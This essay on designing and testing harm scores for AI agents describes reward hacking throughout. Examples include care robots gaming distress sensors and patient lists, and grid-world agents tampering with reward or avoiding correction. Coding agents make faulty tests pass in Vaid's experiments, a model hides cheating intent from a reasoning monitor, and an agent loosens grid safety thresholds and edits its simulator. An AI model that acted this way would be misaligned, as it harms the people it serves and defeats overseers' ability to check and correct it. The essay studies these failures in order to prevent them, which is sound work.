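By this standard, a simple harm formula contains very little information. The three coefficients of the driverless-car injury curve convey at most 96 bits if each is stored as a 32-bit number, not counting the choice of formula. A set of 100,000 yes-or-no judgements conveys at most 100,000 bits. But a harm score based on a language model also draws on the model's training text, which may contain far more than 4 million bits about what people value. Marklund and colleagues argue that a real coding agent would require a prohibitive amount of information, perhaps millions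 or billions of terabytes. Their formula gives such figures only when p and q are extremely small, and nobody has measured either.

The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent. Knowing that a collision at 10 m/s is bad would then not help predict how bad one at 11 m/s is, whereas the purpose of an injury curve is to generalise between them. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, but the groups must still be independent of one another. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. Their argument assumes an extreme form of this tendency, and they leave more realistic generalisation to future work.

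The agent in the theorem also knows its environment fully, maximises the score perfectly and never receives a revised score. The result is more hopeful for agents of limited capability. Marklund and colleagues model the limit as a penalty for departing from the best policies available to an agent with no information. They prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some combination of score and level of optimisation does better than those uninformed policies. The only condition is that some of the policies sometimes turn out better than others.

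They call this "Goldilocks' Law", since too much optimisation leads to catastrophe and too little adds nothing. The proof shows that a suitable score exists, but a designer's score may not be suitable, and the guaranteed improvement may be very small. The proof also gives no way to tell from the score alone how much optimisation is too much.

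## How agents and the people measured can game the score

Gaming means improving a score without improving what it stands for. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so an agent can game a score without intending to deceive. In the care home that estimates distress from residents' voices, a robot could game the score at four links. The examples in the table are invented.

| Link | What the robot does | Why the score improves |
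|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Runs a fan beside the microphone | The recordings miss some of the cries |
| Welfare map | Splits one long, painful procedure into many short ones | The map ignores distress that lasts less than a minute |
| Resident's condition | Gives a resident a sedative | The resident falls silent but is no better |
| List of residents | Gets the most distressed resident transferred | The program no longer counts that person |

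A better microphone would prevent only the first of these.

### Harm followed by repair

A robot that earns its reward by relieving distress may gain from causing some distress to relieve. Whether it does depends on how the reward treats increases. When the reward is drive reduction, a rise in a partner's drive costs as much as an equal fall earns. With a discount factor of 0.9, raising the drive by 0.4 and restoring it one step later brings

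−0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.4 + 0.36 = −0.04

so the agent loses a little. But a designer who thinks of the reward as payment for help might count only the reductions. The −0.4 then disappears and each cycle pays 0.36. An agent that repeated the cycle forever would collect a discounted total of about 1.9, while an agent that left its partner in peace would collect nothing.

Agents have learned loops similar to the one in this illustrative calculation. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that received extra reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward repeatedly. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which extra rewards avoid this fault. If the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state,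 it never changes which policy is best. Any other form may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

A harm score is supposed to change which policy is best, so it can't consist only of a reward of this kind. If Φ is the negative of the partner's drive, the extra reward is D − γD′, where D is the drive before the step and D′ the drive after it. The agent then gains and loses nothing by the cycle of harm and repair, compared with leaving its partner alone. Ordinary drive reduction adds a small penalty to this neutral reward:

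D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

In a task that never ends, only the last term gives the agent a reason to care about its partner. With γ = 0.9, it subtracts a tenth of the drive at every step, which causes the loss of 0.04 in the cycle above. The term is zero when γ = 1, which is why Keramati and Gutkin found that drive reduction without discounting does not protect against temporary deviations.

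Penalising increases in the drive therefore stops the agent from gaining through the loop, but it deters harm only weakly. Even with a welfare weight of 1, hurting the partner for one step is worthwhile if this lets the agent finish its own task sooner and the benefit is 0.05. A designer can strengthen the deterrent by penalising the drive itself at each step instead of changes in it. The same cycle then lowers the reward by 0.4. But the harm term can now never be positive, so the agent gains whenever the program stops counting somebody who is in distress.

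### Agents who drop out of the sum

When somebody dies or leaves, a program may record their drive as zero. In the food-sharing model, a hungry Partner adds 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.50 to the Possessor's drive. If the Partner starves and its drive is set to zero, the Possessor's drive falls by 1.50, and the Possessor receives that reduction as reward. Feeding the Partner would have left about 0.03 of the 1.50 and given a reward of only 1.47, so the Possessor gets slightly more reward when a distressed Partner dies than when it relieves the Partner's distress.

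Yoshida and Man end the episode when either agent starves, so their experiment doesn't show how the Possessor would act after its Partner is gone. A hospital robot would face that situation, because it has to keep working after a patient dies.

Programmers have made a closely related mistake in imitation learning, which trains agents to copy an expert. According to *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, many implementations wrongly give the state at the end of an episode a value of zero. One of its tests has only three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode at once. An algorithm biased towards stopping early looks excellent when every reward is −1 but does badly when every reward is +1. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) also finds that negative rewards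 encourage agents to end an episode and positive ones encourage them to prolong it. A penalty for harm is a negative reward, and an agent can end it by losing the person being harmed.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) repairs the error by giving the state after the end its own reward, r_end, and counting that reward at every later step. The later steps add up to

γ · r_end / (1 − γ)

If the designer subtracts 1.50 per step while the Partner is hungry and keeps doing so after the Partner dies, the discounted total is 0.9 × (−1.50) / 0.1 = −13.5. The score is then no better if the Partner dies than if the Partner stays hungry forever. In practice, training was much less stable when it used the formula directly than when the agent learned the value step by step.

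Under drive reduction, the equivalent fix is to keep the lost partner in the sum with a fixed drive at least as high as any living partner can have. If that drive is 10, the death of a hungry Partner lowers the Possessor's reward by 0.5 × (10 − 3) = 3.5.

With this repair, the designer has to say how much worse death is than hunger. If the number is very large, tiny risks of death outweigh everything else the agent could do for people. The program also needs a record of why somebody has disappeared. A patient who has gone home shouldn't count as dead, but if patients who leave count as zero, the robot can improve its score by discharging the ones in the worst condition.

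An average is even easier to manipulate. Four patients with distress levels of 2, 2, 2 and 10 have an average of 4, and sending away the most distressed patient cuts it to 2. Admitting several contented patients would also lower the average. A designer can prevent both by fixing the list of people at the start, but then the robot has no reason to avoid hurting a visitor who arrives later.

### Confinement, blocked choices and changed answers

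An agent can also raise a score by changing the person's condition in a way the person doesn't consider an improvement. An integrity score is especially open to this because it can miss a loss of freedom, as with the comfortable locked room. If a resident takes a walk every day, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal fall each time, the walks carry a risk of about 3.6% over a year. A robot could eliminate this risk, and so raise the score, by locking the door.

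In one of Yoshida and Man's environments, an agent could improve a score by disabling its partner. Two agents move around an open field, and an agent with energy below −0.7 can't move until the other feeds it. While both can move, each has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that immobilises it, so two agents that start out mobile have about a 63% chance of at least one accident within 1,000 steps. If either agent is immobile, no accidents happen. An agent scored only on accidents and deaths could therefore let its partner's energy sink to −0.85, feed it back up to −0.75 and repeat this indefinitely. The partner would stay alive and avoid accidents, but it would never move. The reward Yoshida and Man used discourages this because it penalises the square of the partner's distance from its setpoint, and that square would stay above 0.56.

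A robot may not need to lock anyone in to game the score. The operation for the patient with a tumour carries a 1% risk of death on the day but greatly improves the chance of living five years. If a robot is scored on the patient's health each day, it scores higher by postponing the operation, and the next day it has the same reason to postpone it again. It could do this just by not passing on the hospital's messages.

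Asking for consent protects people only if the robot can't influence the answer. A robot that talks about broken hips every morning may persuade a resident to agree to keep the door locked. Counting lost options in the score wouldn't prevent this kind of influence, because the robot could leave the door unlocked and still make the resident too frightened to go out.

Questionnaires have the same weakness. On the 2026 EQ-5D scale, a patient who reports slight pain and slight anxiety scores 0.903, and one who reports no problems scores 1. A robot could raise the first patient's score by up to 0.097 without treating them, by making them feel that complaining was ungrateful.

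### Tampering with sensors and with the score itself

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) formally describes how agents can interfere with the process that produces their reward. Input tampering changes how the readings relate to the world, beyond the variation the designer meant to allow, for example by covering the microphone. Reward function tampering changes the program that turns readings into reward, or the feedback that people use to correct it. The care robot would do this if it edited the distress threshold or kept nurses from reporting the program's mistakes.

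They illustrate both in small grid worlds where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, but the designer wants only diamonds there. In one world, stepping on certain squares switches the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive sets both to +1 and then pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area. In another, the agent can put fake diamonds in its own view, and it gets the most reward by filling the view with them and going to the goal area.

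One remedy for reward function tampering is to have the agent judge predicted futures by its current reward function. The care robot would then gain nothing by rewriting the program to report zero distress, because the current program would still count the residents' cries in that future.

But this remedy can make the agent resist correction. In the first grid world, the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks, and the agent can visit a person who will correct the function. An agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids that person and keeps gathering rocks. If it instead plans as though its present function will always govern its actions, it has no reason to avoid the person or to touch the special squares, and it ends up gathering diamonds. The second design is clearly better for a harm score that omits pain, because somebody will need to add pain.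 However, an agent with this design also has no reason to protect a good score from accidental damage.

To counter input tampering, Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the raw readings. A robot that has covered the microphone can still predict that the residents are in distress, so covering it doesn't raise the reward. This works only if the designer can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the distress shows up in some observation the agent could make. Training a model to predict observations doesn't push it to represent anything that never affects them, so pain that a resident hides completely would be missing from the beliefs as well as the readings.

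To deal with answers that the agent has influenced, a third proposal has the agent use the feedback people would have given if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Consent that the robot obtained with stories about broken hips wouldn't count, because the harmless policy includes no such stories. But the agent has to predict what people would have said, and it may ignore a genuine change of mind that the harmless policy would not have brought about. It may also seek more information than people wish to give. Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user.

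These proofs show that, under stated assumptions, an agent has no incentive to tamper. They do not show how to specify a good reward. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails for a harm score as soon as the people being measured learn how the score works.

### When people respond to the score

Suppose a robot gives its time to whichever resident reports the most pain. A resident with a pain level of 3 can get help before one with a level of 5 by reporting 6. Once both have learned to report 10, the robot can't learn anything about their pain from their answers, and a newcomer who answers honestly gets no help. In Yoshida and Man's experiments, the Partner can't exaggerate its hunger because a fixed network calculates its expression from its energy, but people have much more control over what they show.

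People can also put themselves in real danger because they expect the agent to protect them. Geisslinger and colleagues hoped to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of a driverless car by giving less weight to risks to people who create danger. Their planner calculates where each road user could go without breaking traffic rules and assigns them responsibility for possible collisions outside that area, but it always gives some weight to the risks they face.

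This probably wouldn't deter anyone. Suppose the planner's penalty is 0.001 for the delay from braking and 0.05 for the risk to the pedestrian if the car doesn't brake. Halving the weight lowers the second penalty to 0.025, so the car still brakes and the pedestrian still saves a few seconds. If the planner had no other terms, the car would drive on only if the reduction exceeded 98%. Pedestrians have no reason to wait unless the reduction changes what the car does, and a reduction that large would endanger a child chasing a ball. A fine for stepping out would discourage adults without making the car any less careful.

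### Exploiting an agent that cares

An agent can be exploited even if it measures everyone's welfare perfectly. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* simulated agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent weighted its partner's payoff at 0.6 and its own at 0.4, which is a welfare weight of 1.5.

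Over 100 rounds, this agent cooperated 97 to 100% of the time, whatever fixed strategy its partner followed. Against a partner that always defected, it earned 0 per round and the partner earned 5. It predicted the defections almost perfectly, so a better model of its partner would not have helped.

This follows from the payoffs. If the partner is going to defect, an agent with a share of 0.6 gets 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. The agent would prefer to cooperate at any share above 0.2. If the partner is going to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 × (1 − share), so the agent would prefer to cooperate only at a share above 0.4. An agent with a share of 0.3 that always took the better option would therefore cooperate with defectors and exploit cooperators.

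The agent's behaviour is defensible if judged by the sum of payoffs, because the two players get 5 between them when one exploits the other and only 2 when both defect. But the defector has no reason to change, and mutual cooperation would give them 6. With a partner that copied the agent's previous move, each side earned an average of 2.98 per round.

The paper suggests making the agent's concern for its partner depend on how much the partner seems to care in return, but doesn't test the idea. This would suit a trading game better than a harm score, because a robot that protected people less when they seemed selfish could endanger someone it had misjudged. A designer could instead keep the agent's concern fixed and limit how much any one person can claim, such as an hour of the robot's time per day. That would limit the loss to exploitation, but someone who really needed two hours would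 not get enough help.

### What honest reporting requires

Economists have designed mechanisms under which people do best by telling the truth. In the best known, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, each person pays for the loss that their report causes everyone else. Suppose Mia and Tom are choosing between two outings and value each in pounds. The garden is worth £10 to Mia and £2 to Tom, and choir practice is worth £5 to each. The garden wins by £12 to £10. Without Mia's report, Tom would have had choir practice, so she pays the £3 he loses. If Tom claimed that choir practice was worth £8 to him, it would win by £13 to £12. He would then owe the £5 that Mia loses, for an outcome worth only £3 more to him.

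This works if people know how much an outcome is worth to them, can pay, and don't collude. It also treats a pound as worth the same to everyone. Few of these conditions hold for harm. A hospital could hardly charge patients for reporting pain, and a charge would deter the poorest first. Infants and animals can neither report a value nor pay.

Without the payments, far fewer rules can make honesty the best strategy. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule can select any of three or more outcomes and people may have any preferences, someone can sometimes gain by lying unless one person dictates the result. The theorem covers only rules that don't involve chance.

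In some restricted choices, people can't gain by misreporting their preferences. If residents prefer temperatures of 18, 20 and 24 degrees, and each is happier the closer the room is to their own preference, a robot can choose the middle value. The resident who wants 24 gains nothing by asking for 30, because the middle value is still 20. But the rule prevents exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel. A resident for whom 20 degrees is dangerously cold has no more influence than one who finds it slightly chilly, so the robot gets honest answers about preferred temperatures but no information about harm.

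The robot can also check a random sample of reports and penalise false ones. If exaggeration brings a benefit worth 2 and the robot checks one report in ten, a penalty of 20 cancels the expected gain. This can work for a claimed fracture, which shows up on an X-ray. Reports of pain often can't be checked, and a patient who expects to be disbelieved may stop reporting real pain.

### Evidence from trained agents

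In experiments, versions of o3 from later in training sided more with their grader, which suggests that training can make models more inclined to pursue a score. Direct evidence of agents cheating comes mostly from programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Every agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent was counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

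Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Of its agents working alone, 7% cheated. Telling agents in a single sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests greatly increased cheating. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it and had an empty record of teammates' work. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work.

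Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that a cheat in the record may both signal permission and show a method that works, and that a rejection removes only the permission. A warning from an honest teammate was much more effective before the cheat had been accepted than afterwards. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, and 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted.

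Not every model cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating carried over to new problems only in some settings. An agent that went straight on to a second problem cheated in 70% of cases if its first record had shown an accepted cheat, and in 32% if that record had been empty. A new agent that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated in 39% and 32% of cases, respectively.

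The faulty test resembles a fault in a welfare map, since in both cases an agent can satisfy the check without achieving its purpose. But none of the experiments used a harm score, and cheating on these problems hurt nobody. The fault was easy to find, whereas a robot might never find the weak point of a distress program. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the results show how agents respond to instructions and examples, not how training on a harm score would change them. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat.

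Vaid cites earlier work that is more relevant to training. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and optimised strongly, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. Adding a penalty for detected gaming to a harm score could cause the same problem.

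Vaid's results matter most for groups of agents that learn from a shared record. If one care robot discovered that a fan lowers its distress score and the log marked that shift as a success, other robots could copy the method. Relabelling the shift as a failure might not be enough, because the log would still describe the method. Deleting the entry might work better, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

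## Testing the score and relying on it less

A harm score can match the available data well and still have faults that an agent will exploit. Five tests can reveal many of these faults. They range in effort from one that needs only a list of the ways people get hurt to one that requires training an agent.

| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Content: go through the list and see whether each kind of loss raises the score | A real loss, such as pain without injury, leaves the score unchanged |
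| Other outcomes: compare the score with outcomes that played no part in fitting it | People with high scores fare no worse on those outcomes |
| Subgroups: repeat that comparison within groups of people | At the same score, one group is worse off than another |
| Substitution: swap in another defensible map or baseline | The decisions change |
| Optimisation: train a policy on the score and examine its best-scoring behaviour by other means | The score improves but the independent evidence does not |

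### A health score built on spending

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The extra care was for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm, which did not use race as an input, predicted each patient's treatment costs for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

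Spending is a plausible proxy, because sicker people usually receive more care and insurers already record it. But it measures the care people received, so someone who is ill and can't get to a doctor costs little. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity. That is probably true of statistical tests, but a reviewer checking the measure's content could have caught the problem by asking how an untreated illness affects the score.

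The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted costs, its target, about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Comparing health instead of cost revealed the gap. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had worse results for blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Among patients with equal numbers of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so predicting cost more accurately would have preserved the gap.

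Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the disparity but doesn't forecast what a better algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used conditions from the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

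The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It counts mild and severe cases alike and misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap is larger than the count shows. The programme also assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from extra care, and a measure of need can't show whether they would.

### Three defensible targets

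Obermeyer and colleagues then in effect ran a substitution test by training three new predictors that differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of patients each predictor ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
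| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The patients each predictor selects account for at least three times their proportional share of every outcome, so all three predictors would pass a comparison that ignored subgroups. But the proportion of Black patients among those selected nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom row.

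A designer can do the same with a harm score by replacing the map, rerunning the decisions and recording how many change and who loses, as Biz and colleagues did for NICE's new health values. The designer can also test baselines this way, for example by comparing each outcome with no treatment and then with standard treatment. If few decisions change, the choice of map or baseline hardly matters for this use, but if many do, the designer has to justify the choice or use a rule that allows for several maps.

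A target's suitability also depends on its purpose. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) presents Franklin, a model that predicts costs so that Medicare, a US public insurer, can adjust its payments. According to Penn LDI's *Medicaid Risk Contracts In The New ACO LEAD Model*, Franklin more often placed Black and Hispanic patients in lower-cost categories, which its developers attribute to unequal access to care. Predicted cost is a reasonable basis for payments that have to cover costs, but it would be a poor guide to who needs help.

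### What followed the audit

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers kept the same inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

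In October 2019, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business made the algorithm, to stop using it or show that it was not a problem (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). The company defended its product.

A 2024 federal rule prohibited discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" and required health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify their uses of such tools. The deadline for compliance was 1 May 2025, but by then it was unclear how far the government meant to enforce the rule, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a later rule, under a different civil rights law, that ended the use of disparate impact as a test of discrimination.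 Disparate impact means that a policy affects groups unequally, whether or not anyone intended it to. The evidence against the spending algorithm was evidence of disparate impact, since the algorithm did not use race.

Two later papers also return to the case. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares the same three targets and reports that a sample of only 1,024 patients, half of them Black, was enough to identify the least biased one. A subgroup check can therefore work with fairly little data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients an algorithm selects. When the target is a proxy, adding inputs can make the score worse. For example, people who live far from a hospital get less care, so including distance may improve a prediction of spending but make the score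 a worse measure of need.

### Examining the best-scoring behaviour

The spending algorithm only ranked patients. If a designer used spending as a harm score and trained an agent to lower it, the agent could succeed by making appointments harder to get. This problem might not show up in past records, because nobody had been restricting appointments to lower a score.

A designer can look for such behaviour by training a policy in a simulation or a small trial, then having reviewers examine its highest-scoring episodes alongside some ordinary ones, without seeing the scores. The audit suggests that hiding the scores could matter. Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions after the algorithm had flagged particular patients, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which was not significantly different. Choosing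 those with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. Other administrative factors also affected enrolment, so this is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

The evidence must also be beyond the agent's control. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so its code still passes. The outage log and test results would look excellent, but an engineer who inspected the thresholds would find the fault. For the same reason, a grader that follows a written rubric is a poor check on a chatbot trained with that rubric.

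Marklund and colleagues add that designers can usually correct a fault once they know about it, but can't list every fault in advance. A pass is therefore evidence only about agents of similar capability under similar optimisation pressure.

### One decision under three maps

Testing may leave a designer with several defensible maps. Suppose a care robot has to help a resident get up for breakfast, and the designer has one map based on injury, one on pain and one on the resident's preferences. The designer has put them on one scale and considers each equally likely to be right. The figures are invented.

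| Action | Task reward | Harm: injury map | Harm: pain map | Harm: preference map | Average of reward minus harm | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift her in a sling | 12 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Support her as she stands | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait for a nurse | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

A robot that averages over the maps lifts her in the sling. One that picks the action with the best worst case waits for a nurse. If the rule is to keep harm at or below 5 on every map and then maximise the task reward, the robot supports her as she stands.

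Averaging the maps guards against errors that only one of them makes. The manufacturer's combined index is some evidence for mixing measures, though it doesn't show that an average is safe for an agent to optimise. Averaging can also hide a serious loss on one map among small losses on the others. Here, if the other two maps were equally probable, the robot would use the sling unless the preference map had a probability above 0.6. Nor can averaging correct for something that all the maps leave out, such as the resident's embarrassment.

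Keeping the alternatives separate also helps the robot tell when to ask, as with the residents who might find touch painful. If the robot learned which map was right before acting, the average would rise from 8 to 9.

Worst-case choice protects the resident if the least favourable map is right, but it can let a single far-fetched map determine every decision. The limit prevents a large task reward from outweighing a serious harm, but it ignores smaller harms, so under this rule the robot supports her as she stands even though waiting for a nurse has a higher net score on every map. All three rules also depend on the common scale. If the designer halved the numbers on the preference map, the robot would choose the sling under all three.

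### Limits and diminishing returns

One way to build a limit into training is to have the agent raise a safety objective to a threshold before maximising its task reward. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) describes earlier work in which this method balanced the two objectives well, but the agent sometimes stopped doing anything useful during learning because the risk of crossing the threshold was too high.

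Smith and colleagues propose a smooth curve in place of the threshold. Let x be the value of one objective, positive for good results and negative for bad ones. The agent maximises the sum over all objectives of

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and 1 − eˣ′ otherwise, where x′ = −x

Suppose an action scores +10 on the task and −3 on harm. The curve transforms these scores to 2.4 and −19.1, for a total of −16.7. An action that scores +2 on the task and 0 on harm gets 1.1, so the agent prefers it, although a plain sum would favour the first action by 7 to 2. The curve discourages improving one objective by worsening another. In small grid worlds, an agent using the curve learned faster than one using the threshold method on three of four tasks and performed equally well after training.

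The curve makes the choice of units important. If the designer recorded harm in a unit ten times as large, the −3 would become −0.3, and the harmful action would score higher, 2.0 to 1.1. Smith and colleagues found their curve relatively robust to changes of scale, but no curve of this shape is completely unaffected by such changes. They also suggest that balancing several objectives may weaken Goodhart's law, but they did not test this.

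*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a chatbot's harmlessness score. The version it tested replaces a score r above zero with ln(r + 1) and doubles a score below zero. Suppose one answer scores 6 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for each. Both add up to 2, but transforming the harmlessness scores changes the totals to −2 and about 1.7.

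The researchers trained a small model with and without the transformation and had a larger model compare the answers. Excluding ties, the larger model judged the transformed version's answers more harmless 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time. With each tie counted as half a win, the harmlessness figure was 61%, which implies that more than half of those comparisons were ties. When they removed the double penalty, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness fell sharply, because the model often avoided answering. Removing the diminishing returns made little difference, so the double penalty seems to matter more.

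Human reviewers would provide stronger evidence than another model. The threshold of zero is also hard to interpret, because the harmlessness score came from comparisons, which don't fix a zero point.

### Target ranges

For some quantities, both too much and too little are harmful. Smith and colleagues suggest measuring how far such a quantity is from its target and penalising the square of the distance. A designer can widen the target into a range. For a room that should stay between 19 and 23 degrees, the penalty at temperature T would be

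max(0, 19 − T, T − 23)²

This is 1 at 18 degrees and 4 at 25, and going beyond what the resident needs earns no reward. It guards against the kind of fault that led the Possessor, rewarded for the number of meals delivered, to overfeed its Partner.

The rule needs a suitable range for each person, and a range taken from an average may be wrong for someone who is ill. The rule also doesn't correct for a faulty sensor, and a robot could satisfy it by warming the thermometer instead of the room.

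### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule for a score whose direction differs from that of true welfare by at most an angle θ. Training stops when the score's gain per unit of distance moved falls below

sin θ × (length of the score's direction)

In the earlier example of the robot that helps residents walk or keeps them in their chairs, the score was 2x + y, welfare was 2x − y, and the angle between them was about 53°. The score's direction has length √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, so training should stop when the gain falls below 0.8 × 2.24 = 1.79. The gain is 2.24 while the robot can still help residents walk more. When only more time in chairs can raise the score, the gain drops to 1 and training stops. Welfare is then 1.5, instead of the −1 that full optimisation would produce.

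In their simulated worlds, the rule prevented further training from ever lowering the true reward. But it stops training as soon as any reward function within the angle might start to fall, even if the true reward would keep rising. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when the score was close to the true reward.

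The designer also has to know how large θ could be. If the designer of the walking robot believed the angle was at most 20°, the stopping point would be a gain of 0.76. Training would continue, and welfare would fall to −1. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, where these are available.

They also worked out the best worst-case policy among all possible policies, instead of only those along one training path. It maximises

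p − q · tan θ

where p is how far the policy's point lies in the score's direction and q is how far it lies to the side. In the walking example, this gives the same answer as early stopping. Helping with walking and never using the chairs would give a welfare of 2, so caution costs half a unit.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another rule penalises an agent for departing from a policy that people already trust. Marklund and colleagues write the objective as

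λ · E[score] − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ is the trusted distribution over policies, P is the new one and λ sets the optimisation pressure. The best P multiplies each policy's original probability by e^(λ · score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This guards against policies that score well but that the trusted distribution would almost never choose.

Suppose a harmful policy has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the trusted distribution and scores 10 because of an error, while all other policies score 1. With λ = 0.5, the harmful policy's probability rises to about 8%. With λ = 1, it rises to 89%. If the error raised its score to 1,000, the probability would be 96% even with λ = 0.01, so this penalty can fail when errors are very large.

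The penalty also holds back useful changes. If the trusted policy rarely makes a good choice, a strong penalty keeps the new policy from making it often. Marklund and colleagues point out that early stopping has the same disadvantage, because both methods limit what the agent can achieve. They suggest that learning people's preferences continuously during use might reduce risk without limiting the agent in this way, but leave it as an open problem.

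### Keeping counterfactual harm below a limit

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) describes a way to control harm without a welfare map. The method applies to systems that help an expert classify something, such as a system that helps a doctor choose a diagnosis. The system gives the expert a short list of possible answers, called a prediction set, and the expert has to choose from it. Such lists can raise average accuracy, but if the right answer is missing, an expert who would have found it alone has to choose a wrong one.

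"Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets" studies systems that give an expert a list of answers to choose from. It defines harm as a case in which the expert would be right alone but wrong with the system. The list contains the classifier's top answer and every other answer with a classifier score of at least 1 − t, where t is an adjustable threshold. At t = 1 the list contains every answer, so the expert is effectively working alone.

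Nobody can observe the same expert judging the same case with and without the list, so the method needs an assumption. The stronger version of this assumption is that removing wrong answers never causes an expert to miss a right answer that is still on the list. Under that assumption, the list causes harm exactly when the expert would be right without it and it omits the right answer. The designer can count these cases in records of experts working without the list, so nobody has to be exposed to the system.

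Let k be the number of such cases among n records. To keep average harm at or below a limit α, the designer chooses the smallest t for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

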